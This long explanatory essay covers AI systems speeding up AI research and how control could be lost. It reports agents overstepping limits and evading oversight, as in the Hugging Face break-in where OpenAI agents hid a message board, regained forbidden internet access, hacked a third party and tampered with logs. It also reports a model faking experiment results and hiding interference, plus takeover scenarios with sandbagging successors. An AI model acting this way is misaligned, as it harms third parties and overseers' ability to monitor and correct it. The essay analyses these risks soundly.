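AI systems also need something to learn from. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Labs have got around this partly with reinforcement learning, which works well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check answers quickly. Much of AI research can also be checked quickly, since an agent can measure whether a change made training faster. Results in biology take longer to check because researchers have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover.

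Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI software, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to speed up, so AI could advance quickly in some fields and lag in others. A system that was superhuman at optimising code but poor at most other things would be less able to run the farms and power stations that people depend on. But the gap might not last, because such a system could discover a way for models to learn new skills from much less data.

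Some parts of AI research may also improve much faster than others. If training a model involves two processes that each take half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, training will still take at least half as much compute as before. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the remaining part.

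The same reasoning applies to tasks that AI can't do at all. If AI does 90 per cent of research and every task is essential, the human researchers can all move to the remaining tenth and finish it ten times as fast. That bottleneck limits the speed-up of research as a whole to tenfold, however fast the AI is. At 99 per cent, the limit rises to a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Davidson and three economists, which found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

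Tadepalli built a model of this problem. He objected that Jones's equation lets quantity replace quality without limit, so that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI to improve in two ways at once. It has to take over more kinds of task, or the remaining human work limits progress. It also has to get cheaper to run, or the lab spreads the same number of AI researchers over more and more tasks. Each condition has its own r, and both must be above 1.

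To estimate how fast AI is taking over tasks, Tadepalli used METR's measurements of time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. On his central assumptions, every doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that only humans could do before. The r for taking over tasks is 3.45, well above the threshold. The r for running costs is 1.07, as shown in the table.

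He then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The calculation leaves out compute for experiments, perhaps the biggest constraint on progress, and largely leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any human, which could speed up progress the most.

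His more robust finding is that running costs were the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of the draws. Published estimates of how fast those costs are falling differ by a factor of ten, so measuring that rate better would do more to settle the question than measuring anything else in his model.

### The time one turn takes

The loop advances in steps, from one model to the next, whereas Jones's equation treats progress as continuous. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, the time sound takes to travel between them. Listeners may not notice gaps that short, but a three-month training run is a significant delay for an AI lab.

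Ord proved that this generation time determines whether a singularity is possible. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too.

Even growth that isn't a singularity can be too fast for anyone to adapt to. Suppose a system's efficiency starts at 10 and each three-month generation squares it. Efficiency goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and reaches ten million billion within a year.

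A true singularity requires generation times that shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. Halving the time with each generation, as in Solomonoff's example, is quick enough. Generations of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … eventually passes any number. If the times shrink quickly enough, the same small gain in every generation is sufficient.

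No lab is likely to get its generation time close to zero. Ord therefore thinks that if the loop does speed up, growth will by default be faster than exponential but never reach a singularity.

In the scenario he describes, progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human researchers. The growth rate then climbs as AI takes over the research and generations get shorter. Once they can't get any shorter, progress settles into a much faster exponential. It finally levels off near some limit. That limit might come from the chips, the training data, or neural networks themselves, and it might be well below the greatest intelligence that is physically possible.

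For people trying to prepare, the more important question is how much a minimum generation time would slow progress. If efficiency triples every year, it rises about 1.3-fold in three months. To make progress ten times as fast with three-month generations, a lab would have to make each model almost 16 times as efficient as the last. Long training runs could therefore slow progress considerably. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also shorten training, since a run that needs half as much compute finishes in half the time on the same chips. But the lab would have to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training, rather than using them all to make a more capable model.

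Researchers may be unable to tell from early data which kind of growth is under way. A growth rate that rises by the same amount each month never produces a singularity, but a measure of AI that grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after might look as if it were approaching one. Some measures could also reach infinity without much happening. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes goes to infinity as its success rate approaches 100 per cent, and a system that never makes a mistake at routine office tasks need not be a superintelligence.

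### How close present systems are

Most of these calculations begin after AI has fully automated AI research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop could already be sustaining itself while people still do part of the work. They defined a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without more human researchers or more compute.

Their condition multiplies three numbers. The first is the return to research, which they put at 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. The second is how much more productive research becomes when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The third is how strongly the index responds to better software, for which they used 6.5. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is more than 1, so each point on the index must raise research productivity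 by more than 15 per cent.

One point is a small step. It separates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 from Opus 4.7, for instance.

They estimated the actual gain from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 per cent a point, compounded. To meet the 15 per cent threshold over the whole period, the staff would have had to become about nine times as productive.

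Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was getting stronger but was not yet sustaining itself. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, because staff were judging their own productivity. Making engineers four times as productive doesn't make research four times as productive, because research also needs chips.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the last eight points had brought all of the gain, each of them would have been worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

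The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has software efficiency rising tenfold a year, not threefold. Using that figure in their formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which present systems would already have passed. But research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would push the threshold back up. The labs could reduce this uncertainty considerably by publishing how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

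Revenue and investment could keep a software loop going even if it was too weak to sustain itself. Better AI brings in money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of these loops add up. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 and economic loops with a combined strength of 0.4 would together pass the threshold of 1, though neither would alone. The economic loops run only as fast as companies can build factories and data centres, so an explosion that depended on them would be slower and much easier to see from outside.

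## 2023 to 2026: how much AI research AI systems have taken over

In 2023 AI systems could complete only the AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds. Chan and colleagues report that by 2026 the best systems could complete some that take hours or days. The share of the research process that AI has taken over is harder to determine, because most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are measuring how their own staff use their own products.

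### Code and experiments at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's new code. That count is conservative because it includes only lines that went into production. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, counting scripts and experimental code. The share of lines is a poor guide to the share of the work, since an engineer still directs and reviews what Claude writes.

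In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If an agent writes 300 lines where a careful engineer would write 40, the count rises but no more work gets done. People also have to review the extra code, and this review has become a new bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

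When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This would normally have taken two or three days. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another Claude model did the grading.

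Anthropic also gives each new model the same small research problem. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make that code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training. Comparing models is more informative, and it shows a very large improvement at a task with a fixed goal, where progress is measured by running time.

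In another experiment, Anthropic gave the agents more freedom. They investigated whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic measured progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own score and the score the strong model reached when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, designing every experiment themselves and using about $18,000 of compute.

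The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people did, but they were still cheap to run. More importantly, their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and an alignment method is useful only if it works on the models that people need to align. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents did not have to decide what counted as success.

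According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This is probably the most direct measure of automation that either company has published. If people did the remaining 74 per cent at the same speed as before, research as a whole would go at most about 35 per cent faster. Claude helps with much of the rest too, so the real limit is higher, but the share that AI completes would have to rise much further before people stopped being the main constraint.

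### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI measures how often its coding agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. In November 2026 it estimated that in October the agents completed unaided 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35 per cent of assignments to launch one and 25 per cent of those to write code for running finished models. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that they succeeded at 72 per cent of technical questions and 29 per cent of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. The low rates for building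 environments and writing code to run models matter because reinforcement learning depends on such environments, and researchers can't get many more AI workers out of a data centre without good code for running them.

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*, 2026). If researchers learn which tasks agents are good at and hand over more of those, the success rate rises even if the agents don't improve. The success rate could also understate the agents' improvement, since people tend to give harder work to an assistant they have come to trust.

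An agent that succeeds 46 per cent of the time also saves less than 46 per cent of a researcher's time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the researcher has to redo failed tasks from scratch, they spend about 2.1 hours per task on average, about 30 per cent less. Checking is necessary because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct, as TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes. In OpenAI's September data, people also stepped in to help at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

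OpenAI's researchers clearly find the agents worth using. In October, each ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, about 11 times as much as in May, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. But these figures measure what goes into research, and researchers can use a lot of AI on bad ideas.

A better measure of the agents' value comes from a survey that asked 101 OpenAI research staff what they would give up to keep them for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. If 60 people with agents do about as much as 100 without, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 without. That is a large gain, but well below the multiples that staff tend to report when asked directly how much faster they work.

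People still supplied most of the important ideas. Pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and said models helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea alone, but it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

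### Whether AI can choose the right experiment

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to pick problems worth solving, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Critics of the automation figures say that taste is the part of research that matters and that people still supply it. Anthropic replies that ideas on the scale of the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But OpenAI's researchers could point to central ideas behind models released only two months apart, so smaller ideas may matter more than Anthropic suggests.

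Anthropic tested models' research taste using recordings of its researchers' work. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A Claude model that could see how the session had ended rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5 better than the researcher's choice in 51 per cent of cases. For Mythos Preview, a model from several months later, the figure was 64 per cent.

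These moments make the models look better than a typical sample would, because Anthropic chose ones where the researcher had made a mistake. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If both rates held generally, the models' suggestions would be better more than half the time only if researchers went wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The test is good evidence that newer models make better suggestions than older ones, but it doesn't show that a lab should let them take over from its researchers.

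Choosing between whole projects seems harder. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked experienced researchers to compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research, discuss their disagreements and then score the proposals again. On the 92 pairs in the final set, researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The test measures agreement with the researchers, not whether projects succeed, so a model could lose points for choosing a good project that the researchers had underrated. Chan and colleagues cite other work in which AI systems were sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

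*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by running the experiments. It has eight new research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, does the programming. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two attempting each task, and the best human attempt at each task is used for comparison.

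They measured how much chip time the experts and the models each needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for the experts. Chips for experiments are in short supply, so a lab whose researchers need half as much chip time to learn the same thing gets some of the benefit of a second data centre without building one.

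The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. However, the quality of their final results, regardless of how much chip time they used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Newer models reach an expert's level much sooner, but the lead in their final results is not clearly widening any faster.

Each task also comes with a quick, reliable score, whereas researchers at a lab often have to work out how to tell whether they are making progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is in the expected direction, but with only four tasks it is not statistically significant, and the experts had access to the scores, which put the model at a disadvantage. None of the tasks tests whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

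The best human researchers were also more careful to account for luck. They first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This could matter a lot in an automated lab, where a thousand other agents might build on one agent's lucky result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to sort 540 of the AI submissions by originality, from tuning a known recipe to inventing something absent from the literature. None reached the top category, but none of the human experts' submissions did either, so the result is not strong support for the critics. About 72 per cent of the human submissions combined existing methods, 20 per cent tuned a known recipe and 8 per cent changed the structure of an existing method. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

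Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 could not solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers solve in hours or days. They also report that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. Somebody still needs to check all of an agent's results if one in ten is a convincing fake.

### From busier researchers to faster progress

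Researchers who work faster still share the same chips, so METR looked at whether the models themselves were improving faster. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after October 2025, and found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the ratio as 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure for well-defined tasks in general could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

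METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If AI caused about 80 per cent of it, as METR estimated, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without the extra help from AI.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up each person doesn't speed up a company by the same amount.

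METR's estimate has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The result also depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Including the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend.

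Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking how METR decided that AI was responsible for the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That is a reasonable worry for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the secrecy also helps Anthropic compete. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

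OpenAI's figures show a much smaller acceleration than Anthropic's. iXBT reports that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. That is only 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. The comparison is rough, because the periods overlap and the two versions of the index may differ, but it suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may not apply to the whole industry.

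METR has therefore produced decent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at one company, but not that this acceleration causes further acceleration. That would require evidence that the pace keeps rising as researchers use each better model, after allowing for extra staff and chips, and a single year of faster progress is too short to show this. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, though it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

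Anthropic's warning system may have been slow to detect the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also thought the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration under way.

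### When researchers expect AI to do the rest

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, just before most of these changes. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Seventeen described much the same route, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research and finally runs whole projects.

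The interviewees disagreed about the last step. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often expected it to require a conceptual breakthrough. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having ideas, and most of them thought ideas would be harder to automate. A doctoral student argued that ground-breaking ideas are rare and hard to recognise in advance, so a model has little to learn from. Others thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was telling the good ones from the bad.

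The sample is not representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through recommendations or through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, so people who took the subject seriously were more likely to be included. Each side also had reason to distrust the other's judgement. Academics said a colleague who talked about an intelligence explosion risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot", and sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Lab researchers replied that they had watched earlier objections fail one after another.

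When AI systems could handle software tasks of an hour or two, one lab researcher suggested watching for 40-hour tasks, perhaps five doublings away. By the following spring, METR had found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what its tests could measure. Task length had doubled more than three times in well under a year, though 40 hours of well-defined software work is still not the same as a week of research.

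Forecasters who expect full automation soon rely heavily on such trends. Chan and colleagues say that tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate months-long research projects around mid-2028. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI system will train its successor by the end of 2028 above 60 per cent. His estimate also rests on a trend, and he told Axios that if the trend changed at all, it would speed up.

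When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the existing AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from the middle of 2030 to late 2028. The probability that better research taste alone could cause runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts, because nobody knows whether taste improves as fast in a frontier lab as it does on eight well-defined tasks.

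METR's report led several people to move their forecasts earlier. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #194*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made an intelligence explosion in 2027 his baseline scenario, and Paul Christiano, who had long argued that takeoff would be gradual, saw a "material risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind that November, and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question the same month, moved less, however, and gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

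These forecasts concern different events, so they conflict less than their dates suggest. An AI system could train its successor in 2028 while people still did much of the world's other work until 2040, and a "material risk" can be far below 50 per cent. Mowshowitz thought that people had changed their forecasts too much after METR's report, partly because they had changed them too little before it. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz advised people to prepare both for great upheaval in 2027 and for a world that still looks mostly normal in 2029.

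## 2023 to 2026: why control could be lost as people leave the research loop

Self-improvement makes AI with the wrong aims more dangerous because it takes people out of the work of building AI and leaves them less time to respond when something goes wrong. Much of this is still theoretical, but in 2026 the labs saw early versions of some of these problems.

### Fewer people who would notice

Researchers find many faults by accident. Someone who writes a training script, watches the run and reads a sample of the model's answers may notice that the answers have become oddly flattering, even though nobody had thought to test for flattery. If agents do all of that and hand over a summary, nobody can notice it. Chan and colleagues warn that people would lose the opportunity to find and fix problems, and then the expertise to do so. Engineers learn to recognize bad results by producing many of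 them, and a junior researcher who only approves agents' work gets little practice.

The volume of work also makes oversight harder. Suppose a team can properly read 100 code changes a day and catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones it reads. If agents produce 100 changes a day, 10 per cent of the harmful ones get through. If agents produce 1,000, the team can read only a tenth, and about 91 per cent of the harmful ones get through. The team could concentrate on the riskiest changes, but it would first have to identify them.

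The obvious remedy is to have AI check AI, and labs already depend on this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases where Claude models had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. Reviewing them at one a minute would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work.

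The search confirmed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, so the incidents are weak evidence that the models had bad aims. They are better evidence of gaps in oversight, because one happened in January 2026 and Anthropic didn't find it until August, after an earlier AI-assisted search had missed it.

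AI checkers also help less if they all make the same mistakes. If three checkers each miss 10 per cent of problems independently, one problem in a thousand gets past all three, but one in ten does if they all miss the same problems, as copies of one model might. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem and add that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

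### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how such gaps in oversight can add up. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training began leaving each other messages in May, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. Later that month, one internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the people who led the response didn't know about the message board. Their repair of the affected system also erased the messages, and they let the cybersecurity tests resume.

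Within days the agents had set up a new message board and regained access to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems, and after that further into OpenAI's own. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eleven days after the agents got back online and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed a break-in. Chan and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 agents were involved and that they also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

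The agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Many already had the answer but kept hacking because they believed the grading program would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version of the program didn't do.

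Some agents noticed that they were probably exceeding their instructions and carried on. When one paused over this, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Others stopped working on their own tasks and, although nobody had asked them to, gathered access and information that might be useful to the group. This is a small, real example of the instrumental convergence that Bostrom described.

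The evidence doesn't support calling the incident a rebellion, although the headline of Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, makes it sound like one. The agents were pursuing a better score, got in each other's way, and lost their access once OpenAI responded. They were running with reduced safeguards in a test that required hacking. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) described the unreleased model involved as an internal prototype that it had never meant to release and had since deactivated.

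The argument about displacement doesn't depend on AI rebelling. The system that calculates digits of pi would displace people without being hostile to them. The incident shows that agents can leave the environment their developer assigned them, cooperate against its rules and harm a third party before the developer understands what is happening. A takeover would also require them to stay in control after people tried to stop them, and the incident doesn't show that they could.

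### Faults that pass to the next model

OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that agents had increasingly probed for hidden files and weaknesses in their tools. Training had then reinforced this behaviour. A fault can therefore pass from one stage of development to the next without any person or AI intending it.

People can stop a fault from passing from one model to the next if they notice it. In a fully automated loop, though, AI would also write the training data, build the tests and decide which version to keep. A fault in one model could then affect the tools that would otherwise reveal it in the next.

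A model might also do this deliberately. If it cared about its present goals, it would have a reason to build a successor that shared them. It could choose slightly biased training data, weaken a test, or report that a promising safety technique had failed. People who discovered the problem a year later would have to go back to a model from before it began, and they might not know which one that was.

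Deliberate corruption of this kind is still hypothetical, but models in simulations have shown some of the behaviour it would require. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a simulated research project in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. In one run it altered files so that an experiment would appear to work without the change being tested. The researchers chose scenarios likely to produce failures and ran only 20 trials, so these numbers are a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary work. But a lab uses experimental results to decide how to train its next model, so it would be hard to recover if a model faked them.

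### Bigger steps and slower defences

Engineers usually make dangerous technology safer by studying accidents that most people survive. Ord worries that bigger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn this way. If a lab releases a model every three months and progress is ten times as fast as today, each release would bring two and a half years of progress at today's pace. An intermediate model whose failure would have taught people something useful might never exist, or might exist only inside the lab for a few days.

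Investigations take time as well. OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face incident 38 days after the alert. At ten times the present pace, AI would advance in those 38 days as much as it now does in more than a year, and the findings would concern models that the lab had already replaced. A lab can give itself more time only by slowing down, as OpenAI did when it delayed some of its most advanced training after the incident.

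Ord's expectation that capabilities would speed up more than safety research is plausible, because capabilities are easier to measure. An agent can time a thousand versions of a program and keep the fastest. No comparable measure exists for whether a model will stay honest in a situation nobody has thought of. The gap is only a prediction, and labs could narrow it by giving safety research more of their AI workforce.

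Defences that depend on factories and clinics would be harder to speed up. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and inject each person. Even if designing a vaccine took an hour instead of a month, distributing it could still take most of a year. The problem is smaller in computer security, where attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI.

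### Takeover

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that losing control of AI would lead to extinction. They start from the fact that developers grow AI systems rather than design them in detail, so a system's preferences can match its developers' wishes only during training.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving children, and it gave them a taste for sweet food because sugar provided energy. Their descendants invented contraception and sweeteners with almost no energy. Someone who watched early humans eating fruit could hardly have predicted diet cola. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is just as hard to predict what a superintelligence trained to be helpful would end up wanting. They think the world it would most prefer probably wouldn't contain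 any people, though it would still have a use for people's land, energy and materials.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. In their illustrative story, an AI called Sable copies itself out of the company that built it, acquires money and human helpers, and releases a virus. The survivors rely on AI to do the work of the people who died, and eventually Sable no longer needs the survivors.

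Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that developers can try their safety methods only on systems too weak to take over, so the first real test comes with a system that could. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but often can't repair in flight. The argument matters most for an intelligence explosion, because the last system developers tested might be much weaker than the first one able to take over. A slower approach would at least let them test systems that were nearly that strong.

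The evolution analogy supports part of the case. Unlike natural selection, developers can inspect and test a model and retrain it if it behaves badly, and they reward honesty and restraint directly. Even so, the Hugging Face agents pursued a score in ways that OpenAI plainly didn't want, which supports the claim that training can produce the wrong aims. It gives much less support to the further claim that a superintelligence would care so little about people that none would survive, so the "everyone dies" in the title is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

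*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, presents the same worries as a month-by-month scenario. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its research with a series of models. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at roughly 50 times human thinking speed, and together they make a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week. The staff can't follow the work, so they rely on Agent-3, an older and weaker model, to supervise Agent-4. They then find signs, but not proof, that Agent-4 is holding back on safety research and plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

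A committee has to decide whether to stop, with a Chinese rival only a couple of months behind. In one ending, the committee chooses to continue. The successor AI wins the government's trust, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and kills nearly everyone in 2030, once robots make people unnecessary. In the other ending, the company goes back to weaker models whose reasoning people can read, and humanity survives, though a very small group of people controls the AI.

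The scenario helps show how the mechanisms could combine, but it has hundreds of details, and each one makes it less likely. So far the evidence bears only on its opening. Mowshowitz observes that the twofold acceleration METR measured at Anthropic puts events several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Someone could accept his observation and still doubt everything that happens after Agent-4 arrives.

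### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI system seizing it, as Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. Companies need staff and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea spreads only if people repeat it.

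A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a practical reason to keep its population healthy, educated and fairly content. If most of the revenue came from data centres, that reason would largely disappear. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that depend on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

Each step toward losing control can look sensible at the time. A company replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have done so. A ministry does the same because it can't otherwise keep up with the companies it regulates. Companies that no longer need workers then lobby for rules that suit machines, and AI-written news and entertainment make the new arrangement seem normal. Every AI system involved could be doing what its owner asked, so aligning each system wouldn't be enough to prevent the loss of control.

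People who lost their jobs to AI might not be treated as well as pensioners, who do little paid work but are treated fairly well in most rich countries. The displaced workers could still vote and own shares, but votes and shares have force because officials, judges and police officers act on them, and AI could take those jobs too. Chan and colleagues note that automating important state functions would reduce the number of people whose cooperation is needed to seize power. For example, an automated army might obey an order to fire on a crowd that human soldiers could refuse.

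The oil comparison also offers some hope. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it remained a healthy one after oil made it rich. Institutions that people build while they still have bargaining power may therefore outlast the conditions that produced them. Gradual disempowerment could take decades without an intelligence explosion but only a few years with one, which would leave much less time to build such institutions.

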